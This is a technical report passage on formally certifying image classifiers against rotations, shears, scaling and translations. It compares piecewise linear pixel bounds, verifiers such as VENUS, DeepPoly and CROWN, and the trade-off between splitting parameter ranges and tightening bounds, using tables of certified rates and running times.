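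### A slope limit for curves with kinks

The search depends on a valid Lipschitz constant, which is the subject of the other two propositions. Proposition 2 states that the violation $f$ is Lipschitz continuous, and Proposition 3 gives a valid constant. For parameter $m$, it is enough to use

$$L_m=\sup_{\kappa\in\mathrm{Diff}(\mathcal B)}\left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial\kappa_m}\right|,$$

where $\mathrm{Diff}(\mathcal B)$ contains the parameter values at which $f$ has a gradient. The certifier can ignore the kinks, both those of the pixel curve and those where two of PWL's lines cross.

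With one parameter, the kinks are isolated and too few to matter, but with two or more, a path between parameter values can run entirely along a kink. For example, when an image shifts in two directions, a source point can slide along the border between two columns of interpolation cells. The brightness may have no gradient anywhere on this path, because its slope across the border differs between the two sides. It still has a slope along the border, which the proof must also bound.

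Batten and colleagues fill this gap with a lemma that Jordan and Dimakis proved in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020). For a Lipschitz continuous function, the steepest slope in any direction is no larger than the steepest slope in that direction at the points where the function has a gradient. Intuitively, a path just beside the border passes through such points, and because the function is continuous, it changes by almost the same amount along that path as along the border.

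### Tests without parameter splitting

To see what a second piece is worth on wide ranges, Batten and colleagues certified 50 random MNIST images without splitting the parameter range. They used three networks from the 2020 verification competition. Two are fully connected, with two and six layers of 256 neurons each, and the third has two convolutional layers. The verifier was VENUS, an exact verifier based on mixed-integer linear programming, with a limit of 30 minutes per case. In the table, each pair of figures gives the result for single lines first and for PWL second:

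| Network | Transformation | Certified | Counterexample found | Average time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer | Rotation, 5° | 26% → 28% | 74% → 72% | 0.7 → 3.7 |
| Two-layer | Shearing, 0.2 | 20% → 26% | 80% → 74% | 1.2 → 12 |
| Two-layer | Scaling, 1.1 | 24% → 24% | 76% → 76% | 1.1 → 51 |
| Two-layer | Translation, 0.1 | 16% → 16% | 84% → 84% | 11 → 54 |
| Six-layer | Rotation, 15° | 0% → 2% | 12% → 32% | 1,602 → 1,253 |
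| Six-layer | Shearing, 0.5 | 0% → 0% | 16% → 68% | 1,591 → 778 |
| Six-layer | Scaling, 1.3 | 0% → 0% | 24% → 78% | 1,404 → 727 |
| Six-layer | Translation, 0.2 | 0% → 2% | 26% → 74% | 1,397 → 648 |
| Convolutional | Rotation, 10° | 20% → 48% | 2% → 0% | 1,447 → 1,044 |
| Convolutional | Shearing, 0.2 | 18% → 50% | 0% → 0% | 1,548 → 1,044 |
| Convolutional | Scaling, 1.3 | 0% → 10% | 4% → 4% | 1,750 → 1,663 |
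| Convolutional | Translation, 0.15 | 0% → 32% | 2% → 0% | 1,767 → 1,397 |

The convolutional network benefits most. Its certified rate rises from 20% to 48% for rotations of up to 10° either way, and from 0% to 32% for translation. Nearly all of these new certificates come from cases that previously timed out. With single lines, VENUS timed out on 78% of the rotation cases and 98% of the translation cases, compared with 52% and 68% with PWL.

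An exact verifier can eventually decide every case, but a looser input set makes it slower. Tighter bounds on the pixels give tighter bounds on the first layer of neurons, and Batten and colleagues note that this advantage compounds with each further layer. On the two deeper networks, this saves more time than the solver spends on the additional constraints.

They give two reasons why the results for the two-layer network hardly change. The network is the least robust of the three, so they tested it on very small transformations, for which the pixel curves are almost straight and one line fits about as well as two. It also has too few layers for the extra tightness to build up. In addition, VENUS decided every case with either kind of bound, so there were no timeouts for PWL to resolve. The extra constraints mostly added running time, raising the average for scaling from about 1 second to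 51.

The table's counterexamples are misclassified images in the relaxed set, and some of them may not be transformations of the original. For the two-layer network under shearing, PWL certifies 26% of the 50 images, although VENUS had found counterexamples for 80% of them with single-line bounds. At least three images must therefore be in both groups. PWL's proof covers every sheared version of those three, so their counterexamples must be images that the looser set contained but no shear produces.

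This also affects the six-layer network, where PWL certified almost nothing but found far more counterexamples. The single-line sets probably contained most of those counterexamples too, but VENUS couldn't find them within half an hour because looser bounds leave it with more possibilities to search.

PWL's advantage nearly disappears when the parameter range is split. For MNIST rotations of up to 30°, split into ten pieces, VENUS certified 90.8% of the correctly classified images with single lines and 92.9% with PWL, a difference of two images out of 98. For combined rotation and shearing on CIFAR-10, split into four pieces, the rates were 65.0% and 66.0%. The curves are close to straight over narrow pieces, which is why single lines were enough for Cohen and colleagues on pieces of 1°.

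It is unclear how much a third or fourth piece would help in practice. All published results use at most two pieces on each side, and each further piece adds a constraint for every pixel. Batten and colleagues suggest choosing the number of pieces according to how strongly the pixel curve bends, but leave this to future work.

### A faster implementation

Computing the bounds with the original code is slow. For a CIFAR-10 image rotated by up to 5°, it takes about 15 minutes before the verifier even starts. Durand, Gariel and colleagues rebuilt PWL in 2026 for *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, which extends it to camera motion. They first checked that several stages of their program reproduced the original results bit for bit, then made these changes:

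- Both bounds can have two pieces. The original code added a second piece on only one side of each pixel's curve.
- The search halves the parameter range from the first round, which reduces the number of steps it needs.
- The program processes many pixels in parallel.
- The slope calculation is more accurate.

They compared the two programs on 2D rotations, again with the original first in each pair:

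| Data and range | Average area between bounds | Search steps | Time per image (s) | Time with equal search steps (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5° | 0.00948 → 0.00942 | 124 → 17.5 | 87.6 → 7.0 | 87.6 → 12.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 5° | 0.01094 → 0.01083 | 124 → 35.5 | 910 → 99 | 910 → 148 |
| MNIST, 20° | 0.0933 → 0.0881 | 137 → 72.5 | 90.3 → 36.2 | 90.3 → 24.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 20° | 0.151 → 0.140 | 124 → 90.5 | 891 → 531 | 891 → 415 |

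For CIFAR-10 at 5°, most of the speed-up comes from running pixels in parallel. With the same number of search steps as the original, the time falls from 910 seconds to 148, and stopping earlier reduces it to 99. The improvement is smaller at 20° because, according to Durand and colleagues, the search spends much of its time splitting intervals that fail to converge. Running the search for the original's fixed number of steps was faster in this case than letting it run until it met its stopping rule.

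The bounds are at most 1% tighter at 5°, but at 20° they are 6% tighter on MNIST and 7% tighter on CIFAR-10. The shape of the pixel curves may explain why the gain depends on the range. The curve for pixel (5, 1) bends in only one direction, so a second piece tightens the upper bound but not the lower one. Over a wider range of angles, more of the curves bend both ways, so a second piece helps on both sides.

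## Passing the bounded set through the network

A verifier built for pixel noise takes a constant lower and upper limit for every pixel. After the first step of certification, most certifiers instead have lines in κ that bound each pixel's value from below and above. Replacing each lower line with its lowest value and each upper line with its highest would give constants that any noise verifier could use, but it would lose the information that a single κ determines all the pixels together. DeepPoly and CROWN can use that information with one extra substitution.

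### Tracing an output bound back to κ

To bound a margin, DeepPoly and CROWN substitute backwards through the layers until only pixels remain:

$$\text{margin}\;\ge\;\sum_p a_p x_p + c.$$

Here $x_p$ is the value of pixel $p$, and the numbers $a_p$ and $c$ come from the network's weights and the relaxations of its ReLUs. For pixel noise, the verifier would now insert constants. For a geometric transformation it inserts the lines $\ell_p(\kappa)\le x_p\le u_p(\kappa)$, using the lower line where $a_p$ is positive and the upper line where it is negative:

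$$\text{margin}\;\ge\;\sum_{a_p>0}a_p\,\ell_p(\kappa)+\sum_{a_p<0}a_p\,u_p(\kappa)+c\;=\;A\kappa+B.$$

The verifier combines the slopes of all the pixels into $A$ before inserting any value of κ, so opposing slopes cancel. The minimum of $A\kappa+B$ lies at one end of κ's range. With several parameters, the verifier picks an end for each one separately.

Suppose that κ runs from 0 to 1, pixel $x_1$ stays within 0.05 of κ, and pixel $x_2$ stays within 0.05 of 1 − κ. One pixel brightens as the other darkens, which can happen when a pen stroke moves between them. A ReLU neuron receives $x_1+x_2-1.2$.

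With intervals, each pixel lies in [−0.05, 1.05], so the neuron's input lies between −1.3 and 0.9. The verifier can't tell whether the neuron is on or off. Restricting the pixels to [0, 1] only narrows the range to [−1.2, 0.8]. Tracing the input back to κ gives

$$\begin{aligned}
x_1+x_2-1.2&\le(\kappa+0.05)+(1-\kappa+0.05)-1.2=-0.1,\\
x_1+x_2-1.2&\ge(\kappa-0.05)+(1-\kappa-0.05)-1.2=-0.3.
\end{aligned}$$

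The neuron is therefore always off. Its output is exactly 0, and the verifier needs no relaxation for it.

DeepPoly and CROWN trace every hidden neuron back in this way. CROWN-IBP saves time by using intervals for the hidden neurons and tracing back only the final scores. In the example, it would treat the neuron as undecided and use the upper line for a ReLU with input between −1.3 and 0.9. Tracing that line back to κ gives an upper bound of 0.49 on the output, compared with 0.9 from intervals alone.

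The gain depends on the weights. For a neuron that receives $x_1-x_2$, the slopes add up instead of cancelling, and both methods give a range of −1.1 to 1.1.

Even with the link to κ, each pixel can lie anywhere between its two lines, independently of the other pixels. The resulting uncertainty in a first-layer neuron's input is the sum of the gaps between the lines, each multiplied by the absolute value of that pixel's weight. In the example this is 0.2. If a neuron is connected to all 784 pixels of an MNIST image with weights of ±0.1, an average gap of only 0.005 produces an uncertainty of 0.39. This helps explain why small reductions in the gap raised DeepG's certified rate so much.

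### Which tools keep the link

Preserving the link between pixel values and transformation parameters requires both an input set that contains it and a verifier that can use it. Interval bound propagation would reduce DeepG's linear bounds to constants at the first layer, and DeepPoly can't recover the link if the input set has already lost it.

| Method | Input to the verifier | Verifier | Link to κ |
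|---|---|---|---|
| The 2019 interval method for rotations | Pixel intervals | DeepPoly | Lost |
| FGV | Pixel intervals | Interval bound propagation | Lost |
| Semantify-NN | κ, with the transformation as extra layers | Linear bound propagation | Kept |
| DeepG | One line on each side of a pixel | DeepPoly | Kept |
| Super-DeepG | κ, with the transformation as one layer | CROWN or CROWN-IBP | Kept, but with CROWN-IBP only in the final pass |
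| PWL | Several lines on each side | VENUS | Kept |

Large networks show how much can depend on the input set. Balunović and colleagues certified two CIFAR-10 networks with residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output. They tested rotations of up to 2° either way:

| Network | Neurons | Accuracy | Certified, intervals | Certified, DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
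| ResNet-Tiny | 312,000 | 83.8% | 1.3% | 91.1% |
| ResNet-18 | 558,000 | 40.2% | 77.8% | 82.2% |

The certified rates must be percentages of correctly classified images, since the rates for ResNet-18 exceed its accuracy. DeepG's bounds certify about 76% of all images for the smaller network and 33% for the larger one. Intervals do well on ResNet-18 because Balunović and colleagues trained it with DiffAI, which makes networks easier to certify with coarse bounds but considerably less accurate.

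These figures overstate the value of the link itself, because the interval method also gives each pixel too wide a range. Singh and colleagues provide a cleaner test, in which they merged 10,000 pieces into one box. That run failed even though its limits on each pixel were nearly exact.

### The same set as a mixed-integer program

VENUS, the exact verifier that Batten and colleagues use, describes the network as a mixed-integer linear program. In such a program, κ can simply be another variable. Batten and colleagues don't write the program out in full, but it follows from their pixel bounds and their statement of the verification problem. For each wrong class $i$, the solver has to

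$$\begin{aligned}
\text{minimise}\quad & y_c-y_i\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \kappa_{\min}\le\kappa\le\kappa_{\max},\\
& \underline w_{p,j}^{\top}\kappa+\underline b_{p,j}\le x_p\quad\text{for every pixel }p\text{ and lower line }j,\\
& x_p\le\overline w_{p,j}^{\top}\kappa+\overline b_{p,j}\quad\text{for every pixel }p\text{ and upper line }j,\\
& 0\le x_p\le1\quad\text{for every pixel }p,
\end{aligned}$$

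together with the constraints that compute the scores $y$ from the pixels, including a switch for each undecided ReLU. The image is certified if the minimum is positive for every wrong class.

The same κ appears in every pixel's inequalities, so they constrain the pixels jointly. Piecewise linear bounds only add more inequalities of the same kind. With one lower and one upper line per pixel, an MNIST image needs 1,568 inequalities, and each additional line per pixel adds 784.

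The switches for the ReLUs take the most time. The neuron that receives $x_1+x_2-1.2$ needs a switch if the verifier has only the interval from −1.3 to 0.9 for that input, but not if the verifier has shown that the neuron is always off. By removing switches, a tighter input set can save more time than its extra inequalities add.

Limiting pixel values to between 0 and 1 removes values that no pixel can have. For pixel (5, 1) of the rotated MNIST digit, the upper line 1.02 − 0.25φ exceeds 1 at small angles even before the correction raises it. The limits also help with the black background, which makes up most of an MNIST image. If the certifier shifts every line by the full tolerance ε, a pixel that stays black is bounded by −ε and ε, and the constraint $x_p\ge0$ removes half of that range. DeepPoly keeps only one upper and one lower expression per pixel for its backward substitution, so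 each bound would have to be either the line or the constant.

When the minimum is negative, the solver returns a misclassified image from the relaxed set, along with a value of κ. Rotating the original image by that κ and running the network on it once would show whether the network really misclassifies the image at that angle, although Batten and colleagues don't describe this check.

### How much the verifier contributes

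Batten and colleagues tested VENUS both with single lines and with two-piece bounds, on two tasks for which DeepG's results with DeepPoly were available. This separates the effect of the verifier from that of the input set:

| Task | Single lines, DeepPoly | Single lines, VENUS | Piecewise bounds, VENUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation ±30° | 87.8% | 90.8% | 92.9% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation ±2° and shearing ±2% | 54.2% | 65.0% | 66.0% |

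Changing the verifier adds 3.0 points on MNIST and 10.8 on CIFAR-10. Adding the second piece then gains another 2.1 points on MNIST and 1.0 on CIFAR-10. Those first gains also include the effect of the limits of 0 and 1, which Batten and colleagues added when they changed the verifier. They acknowledge that most of the improvement on CIFAR-10 comes from the verifier.

On MNIST, the three rates correspond to 86, 89 and 91 of 98 correctly classified images. DeepG failed to certify 12 images, but its later run with narrower pieces showed that all 12 are robust. If the experiments used the same images, VENUS certified three of these 12, and the second line allowed it to certify two more. On the remaining seven, VENUS either ran out of time or found a misclassified image that belongs to the relaxed set but is not a rotation.

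The gain on CIFAR-10 is less certain. DeepG's 54.2% is consistent with certifying 39 of 72 correctly classified images, but no whole number of images out of 72 gives 65.0% or 66.0%. Batten and colleagues must have used a different sample or a different way of counting, which may account for part of the 10.8-point gain. The comparison between one and two pieces doesn't have this problem, because both rates come from Batten and colleagues' own experiments.

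### Where the time goes

Researchers seem to disagree about which step is slow. Balunović and colleagues write that computing the bounds takes only a small part of the total time, but Yang and colleagues call this step the main bottleneck of existing geometric verifiers, including DeepG.

Both can be right, because the two steps depend on different things. The time to bound the images depends on the number of pixels, the number of pieces and the precision, but not on the network. The time to check the network depends on its size and on the verifier, and it also grows with the number of pieces. Published timings fall on both sides:

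| Experiment | Bounding the images | Checking the network |
|---|---|---|
| DeepG and DeepPoly, ResNet-Tiny | 25 s | 528 s |
| DeepG and DeepPoly, ResNet-18 | 25 s | 1,652 s |
| PWL and VENUS, two-layer MNIST network, 5° rotation | about 88 s | 3.7 s |
| PWL and VENUS, convolutional MNIST network, 10° rotation | about 90 s | 1,044 s |

On the residual networks, running DeepPoly takes 21 and 66 times as long as computing DeepG's bounds. ResNet-18 has 1.8 times as many neurons as ResNet-Tiny but takes 3.1 times as long to check. This is roughly what one would expect if the verifier has to trace each additional neuron back through the earlier layers, but two networks with different designs aren't enough to establish a rule.

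The PWL rows are rough because they combine times from two sources. The VENUS times are Batten and colleagues' averages, which almost certainly don't include computing the bounds, since the average for the two-layer network with single lines is under a second. The times for the bounds come from the supplement to *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, which reports how long the original PWL code took for rotations of 5° and 20°. Computing the bounds takes almost the same time in both PWL rows, so which step is slower depends on the network.

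A faster verifier can also make computing the bounds the slower step. When Cohen and colleagues certified CIFAR-10 rotations of up to 10° with 10 samples, Super-DeepG took 1.90 seconds per image to compute the bounds and verify the network, so the 20 runs of the verifier on a network with 45,216 neurons took less than two seconds altogether. With such a network and verifier, the 25 seconds DeepG needs to compute bounds for a much smaller range of angles would account for most of the total time.

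Yang and colleagues considered a case where the two steps differ even more in speed. They wanted to certify images during training, which requires new bounds at every training step. Interval bound propagation is so fast that almost any method of bounding the images would take longer than passing the bounds through the network.

### Today's verifiers and the input sets they accept

The annual verification competition is the best guide to which verifiers lead, although most of its tasks don't involve geometric transformations. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked α,β-CROWN first, NeuralSAT second and PyRAT third. NeuralSAT combines bounds on the network with search techniques from logic solvers, and PyRAT comes from the French research organisation CEA.

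In 2026, α,β-CROWN won again, with 2,344.0 of 2,400 possible points in the main track. Ladner and colleagues list Vibecheck second with 2,278.6 points and PyRAT third with 1,813.6, just ahead of NeuralSAT. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created Vibecheck in two months with the coding agent Claude Code. VENUS did not enter in either year. Elena Botoeva, first author of the paper that Batten and colleagues cite for VENUS, competed in 2026 with a newer verifier, Bright, which placed seventh.

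Until recently, the competition's file format for properties, VNN-LIB, could describe an input set only as one or more boxes. It could not express linear relations between inputs, such as pixel bounds that share a κ. Version 2.0, new in 2026, allows linear and even non-linear constraints. Every benchmark in the main track came with a version in the new format, but the tools used the old version when the new one contained something they didn't support. Four of the six benchmarks in the secondary track existed only in the new format, and α,β-CROWN had the top score on all six. But none of the benchmarks described in the 2026 report uses linear pixel bounds like DeepG's, so the results don't show how well the leading tools would handle them.

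The old format was a narrower restriction than the methods behind it. PyRAT and another entrant, CORA, use zonotopes, which write every quantity as a constant plus multiples of shared symbols that range from −1 to 1. The two pixels that move in opposite directions become

$$x_1=0.5+0.5e_0+0.05e_1,\qquad x_2=0.5-0.5e_0+0.05e_2,$$

where $e_0$ stands for κ. In $x_1+x_2-1.2$ the symbol $e_0$ cancels, and the range is again −0.3 to −0.1. This works exactly when a pixel's two lines are parallel; otherwise the certifier has to widen the gap until they are. Star sets, which NNV, nnenum and Vibecheck use, also allow linear inequalities between the symbols and can therefore represent any pair of lines, as well as piecewise linear bounds.

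A verifier that accepts only boxes can still receive the exact set if the user adds a layer in front of the network. The new inputs are κ and one number $s_p$ between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and the layer computes

$$x_p=\max\bigl(\ell_p(\kappa),\,\min(u_p(\kappa),\,s_p)\bigr).$$

As $s_p$ runs from 0 to 1, the pixel takes every value within its bounds that is also between 0 and 1. ReLUs can express the maximum and minimum exactly, but this takes at least two ReLUs per pixel, or 1,568 for an MNIST image. A verifier that relaxes each of them with straight lines would lose some of the precision gained from the linear bounds.

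Competition entrants have used similar workarounds. In a benchmark called LinearizeNN, the permitted outputs depend on the inputs, so its creators added a connection that copies the inputs to the outputs. Another benchmark places a generative network that imitates shearing in front of an MNIST classifier. A proof for the combined network covers only the images the generator can produce, which may not include every true shear of the original.

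For single linear bounds, Super-DeepG can be connected most directly to α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier, because both build on the auto_LiRPA library. α,β-CROWN adds a branch-and-bound search.

The competition results give some idea of how much that search can contribute. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University entered SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that looks for counterexamples and then tries CROWN and a version of CROWN with optimised slopes. In the 2026 main track, it proved 544 properties, compared with 1,982 for α,β-CROWN. The difference would probably be smaller on an unselected set of images, because the creators of several benchmarks had removed the properties that plain CROWN could prove. Cohen and colleagues report no run with branch-and-bound for geometric transformations, so it is unknown how many more images Super-DeepG's bounds could certify if combined with branch-and-bound.

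## Splitting the parameter range, tightness and running time

A certifier can usually certify more images by splitting the parameter range into pieces, whichever bounds and verifier it uses. An image is certified only if the proof succeeds on every piece, even when there are thousands.

Each piece also requires a run of the verifier. How many pieces a method needs depends on how quickly its bounds tighten as the pieces get smaller, and this rate differs greatly between interval and linear bounds.

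### How the gap shrinks with the width of a piece

None of the papers compared below gives a general formula for how far apart the lower and upper limits of a single pixel curve must be on a piece of width $w$. The following estimates were derived for this report and are only a rough guide.

Constant limits on a piece have to cover every value the curve takes there. If the curve has slope $S$ throughout a piece of width $w$, it changes by $Sw$, so the limits are $Sw$ apart.

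The gap between the two bounding lines depends only on how the curve bends, because adding the same line to the curve and both bounds leaves the gap unchanged. We can therefore assume that the curve is level in the middle of the piece. On a smooth stretch with curvature $M$ (the rate at which the slope changes), the curve is then roughly $-M\kappa^2/2$ for $\kappa$ between $-w/2$ and $w/2$. This equals 0 in the middle and $-Mw^2/8$ at both ends, so two lines $Mw^2/8$ apart enclose it.

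At a kink, the slope jumps by $J$. If the kink is in the middle of the piece, the levelled curve is $-J|\kappa|/2$, which equals $-Jw/4$ at both ends, so the gap is $Jw/4$. A kink nearer the edge of the piece adds less to the gap, and one exactly on the edge adds nothing.

Solving for $w$ gives the number of pieces that keep the gap below a target $g$ over a range of total width $R$:

| Bound | Gap on a piece of width $w$ | Pieces needed |
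|---|---|---|
| Interval | $Sw$ | $SR/g$ |
| Lines, smooth stretch | $Mw^2/8$ | $R\sqrt{M/(8g)}$ |
| Lines, kink in the middle | $Jw/4$ | $JR/(4g)$ |

Halving the width of each piece reduces the gap between the linear bounds to a quarter where the bounded function is smooth, but only to a half where it has a kink. With interval bounds, the gap halves in both cases.

The five listed values of the MNIST pixel (5, 1) suggest a slope of up to 1.75 per radian, a curvature of about 3 and a jump in slope of about 0.8 at kinks. For a range of ±30° and a target gap of 0.005, the level at which DeepG's average gap stopped improving, the formulas give 367 pieces for intervals, 10 for lines on smooth stretches and 42 for lines at kinks. These pieces are about 0.16°, 6° and 1.4° wide, close to the 0.25° that FGV uses on MNIST and the 6° and 1° used in tests of DeepG and Super-DeepG. The agreement is partly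 luck, since the estimates come from only one of the image's 784 pixels.

The interval estimate also assumes the narrowest possible interval. FGV's intervals are wider, but the extra width shrinks in proportion to $w$ too, so it only multiplies the number of pieces by a constant factor.

### Where the kinks are

Bounja and Sakat (2026), in *Tangent incompleteness under coupled image transformations*, give a formula from which the size of the jump follows. Suppose a source point moves along a row and passes exactly over a pixel of brightness $p_0$, whose neighbours in the row have brightness $p_{-1}$ and $p_1$. Per unit of distance moved, the slope changes by

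$$p_{-1}-2p_0+p_1.$$

Evenly increasing brightness, such as 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, produces no jump in slope. A white stroke one pixel wide on a black background, with values 0, 1, 0, produces the largest possible jump, from a slope of 1 to −1. If such a peak lies in the middle of a piece, linear bounds are no better than an interval, as with the pen stroke that sweeps across a pixel.

At κ = 0 there is no transformation and every source point lies exactly on a pixel, so all the pixels can have a kink there. Splitting the range at 0 puts these kinks on the border between two pieces, where they do no harm. Dividing a symmetric range into any even number of equal pieces includes this split.

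A certifier can't avoid the other kinks in this way, because they occur at different angles for different pixels. In a rotating 28×28 image, an average source point crosses a grid line about once every 4°. A typical pixel therefore has one or two kinks in a 6° piece, while only about a quarter of the pixels have one in a 1° piece. (Many of these are harmless because the area around them is evenly black.)

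### Several parameters

With $d$ parameters, the total number of pieces is the product of the numbers for each parameter. Making the gap ten times smaller therefore takes $10^d$ times as many pieces with intervals. With lines, it takes about $3.2^d$ times as many on smooth stretches, but $10^d$ times as many where kinks dominate.

Yang and colleagues list the piece widths they used with FGV, from which the following counts can be worked out. Their times are for networks they trained for FGV and an A100 GPU:

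| Data | Transformation | Pieces per parameter | Total pieces | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Rotation ±30° | 240 | 240 | 0.00045 s |
| MNIST | Shift ±2 pixels in both directions | 80 × 80 | 6,400 | 0.0090 s |
| MNIST | Scaling ±5%, rotation ±5°, contrast ±5%, brightness ±0.01 | 20 × 80 × 2 × 1 | 3,200 | 0.0048 s |
| MNIST | Shearing ±2%, rotation ±2°, scaling ±2%, contrast ±2%, brightness ±0.001 | 16 × 64 × 16 × 1 × 1 | 16,384 | 0.024 s |
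| CIFAR-10 | Rotation ±10° | 100,000 | 100,000 | 0.465 s |
| CIFAR-10 | Rotation ±2°, shearing ±2% | 400 × 160 | 64,000 | 0.263 s |
| CIFAR-10 | Scaling ±1%, rotation ±1°, contrast ±1%, brightness ±0.001 | 400 × 400 × 4 × 1 | 640,000 | 2.725 s |

The running time is almost exactly proportional to the number of pieces, at 1.4 to 1.9 microseconds per piece on MNIST and 4.1 to 4.7 on CIFAR-10. Contrast and brightness need few pieces because they change the pixels only slightly over these ranges.

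The number of pieces stays manageable only because the tests with more parameters use narrower ranges. In the MNIST test with five parameters, widening the rotation from ±2° to ±30° at the same precision would multiply the number of pieces by 15.

Tighter bounds allow far fewer pieces. For the same combination of rotation and shearing on CIFAR-10, Batten and colleagues split each range in half and ran PWL on only four pieces, but their exact verifier, VENUS, took about 50 seconds per piece.

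### FGV's plateau on other networks

If the estimates above held without limit, FGV could make up for its loose intervals by using enough pieces. Cohen and colleagues tested this on the networks that Balunović and colleagues had trained with transformed images and adversarial noise, but not for interval bounds. They made FGV's pieces ten times narrower at each step:

| Test | Certified by FGV as the pieces shrink | FGV's largest run | Certified by Super-DeepG | Super-DeepG's run |
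|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, rotation ±10° | 6%, 19%, 23%, 23% | 10 million pieces, 443 s | 65% | 20 pieces, 1.90 s |
| CIFAR-10, scaling ±1% | 5%, 19%, 24%, 24%, 24% | 4 million pieces, 166 s | 75% | 2 pieces, 0.20 s |
| CIFAR-10, shearing ±2% | 3%, 20%, 22%, 23%, 23% | 1.6 million pieces, 67.5 s | 69% | 2 pieces, 0.18 s |
| MNIST, rotation ±30° | 0%, 58%, 70%, 70% | 240,000 pieces, 28 s | 98% | 60 pieces, 0.40 s |

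For CIFAR-10 rotations, FGV stops at 23% even with pieces of 0.000002°. Super-DeepG certifies 65% with pieces half a million times as wide.

The times put FGV at a disadvantage because it computes its interpolation grid once for all the images in a batch, and these tests used only 100. On CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture and pieces of the same width, FGV took 5.39 seconds per image with 100 test images and 1.04 seconds with 10,000. Batch size is probably the main reason for this difference, but it can't explain the plateau.

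The plateau is puzzling, and Cohen and colleagues don't explain it. As the pieces shrink, each pixel interval shrinks in proportion. Interval bound propagation magnifies these intervals by at most a fixed factor for a given network, so the widths of the class-score intervals also shrink towards zero. Super-DeepG proved that the network classifies 65 of the CIFAR-10 images correctly at every angle in the range. With exact arithmetic and the same definition of rotation, FGV should therefore certify all 65 once its pieces are narrow enough.

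Rounding error is one possible cause, although this is an inference. FGV runs on PyTorch, which by default uses 32-bit numbers with about seven significant digits. Near 10°, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 0.00000085° apart, so a piece of 0.000002° is only two or three rounding steps wide. Cutting it further could hardly make the intervals more precise.

But rounding can't easily explain the MNIST result. FGV reaches 70% with pieces of 0.0025° and does no better with pieces of 0.00025°, which are still at least 70 rounding steps wide. The two programs may also rotate images slightly differently, for instance at the border. If so, FGV would be checking images that Super-DeepG's proof doesn't cover. Comparing the pixel values that both programs produce at the same angles would be a simple way to check this.

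The plateau is not a general limit for networks without special training. Yang and colleagues trained their own CIFAR-10 network on rotated images with adversarial noise, and FGV certified 38.8% of 10,000 images using pieces 0.0002° wide. Cohen and colleagues got 19% at that width on the older network.

On TinyImageNet, Cohen and colleagues used a network from the 2024 verification competition that had no geometric training and classified 59 of their 100 test images correctly. For scaling of up to 2%, FGV certified 35% and Super-DeepG 36%. For shearing of up to 2%, the rates were 47% and 48%. Super-DeepG took about a third as long as FGV in both tests.

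For rotations of up to 5°, Super-DeepG certified 18% in 3.73 seconds per image. FGV certified 2% with pieces of 0.0003° and 10% with pieces of 0.0002°, the latter in about 10 seconds, but ran out of memory at 0.0001°. Its rate was still rising steeply, and checking the pieces in smaller batches might have allowed it to go further.

### Networks trained for FGV

The two tools are much closer on networks that Yang and colleagues trained for interval bounds. Here Cohen and colleagues adjusted the width of Super-DeepG's pieces until its certified rate roughly matched FGV's, then compared the running times. The first figure in each pair is FGV's:

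| Test | Certified | Pieces | Time per image (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation ±30° | 94.2% and 94.3% | 240 and 30 | 0.0020 and 0.17 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation ±10° | 63.2% and 63.1% | 100,000 and 1,600 | 1.04 and 0.97 |
| TinyImageNet, rotation ±5° | 13.1% and 13.0% | 10,000 and 125 | 0.79 and 1.28 |
| TinyImageNet, scaling ±2% | 15.2% and 15.9% | 2,000 and 40 | 0.16 and 0.48 |
| TinyImageNet, shearing ±2% | 18.7% and 19.4% | 2,000 and 40 | 0.17 and 0.54 |

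On MNIST, FGV is 85 times as fast as Super-DeepG. It needs eight times as many pieces, but Super-DeepG spends nearly 700 times as long on each one. On CIFAR-10, Super-DeepG spends about 60 times as long on each piece but needs about a sixtieth as many, so the two methods take about the same total time.

Because the rates match by design, the table doesn't show how many more images Super-DeepG could certify on these networks with narrower pieces.

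The table also shows that the suitable width depends on the network, even with the same bounds. On CIFAR-10, Super-DeepG certified 65% with 1° pieces on the older network and 63.1% with 0.0125° pieces on the network trained for FGV, which is more accurate.

### A few wide pieces or many narrow ones

Batten and colleagues argue against relying on splitting. Each piece requires another run of the verifier, which they say "can be hugely time consuming and not scalable", and the certifier must also compute new bounds for it. With tight verifiers, they consider it much more efficient to add lines to each pixel curve, as PWL does, and run the verifier once.

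Cohen and colleagues respond with cheap pieces. In the MNIST test with rotations of up to 30°, PWL certified 91 of the first 100 test images, by their count, with pieces of 6°. (Batten and colleagues describe ten "3-degree sub-problems", which cover the range only if each extends 3° either way.) Their results for Super-DeepG on the same test were:

| Method | Piece width | Samples per piece | Sub-intervals per piece | Certified | Time per image |
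|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWL | 6° | not given | not applicable | 91% | 28.3 s |
| Super-DeepG | 6° | 1,000 | 14,500 | 86% | 1.14 s |
| Super-DeepG | 1° | 1,000 | 14,500 | 98% | 8.54 s |
| Super-DeepG | 1° | 10 | 250 | 98% | 0.40 s |

PWL is more precise than Super-DeepG for pieces of the same width. But with 1° pieces, Super-DeepG certifies every image that the network classifies correctly, in about a seventieth of PWL's time. The gap in running time is probably larger, because PWL's 28.3 seconds almost certainly cover only the verifier.

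The derivation above helps explain why splitting works so well. Adding a second line on the side the curve bulges towards reduces the average gap by a quarter on a smooth stretch and by half at a kink in the middle. Splitting the piece in two reduces the gap by three quarters on a smooth stretch and halves its largest possible value at a kink. Splitting is therefore at least as effective by this measure, but it doubles the number of runs, while a second line adds only one inequality per pixel.

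PWL's input set is convex, so it contains averages of rotated images however many lines PWL uses. Splitting the parameter range into narrower pieces makes these averages less harmful, because the rotated images in each set are closer together.

The choice then depends on how long one run of the verifier takes and how many parameters there are. VENUS took about 2.8 seconds per 6° piece, and Super-DeepG took under 7 milliseconds per 1° piece, including the time to compute the bounds. With one or two parameters and a fast GPU verifier, many narrow pieces are better, as Cohen and colleagues argue.

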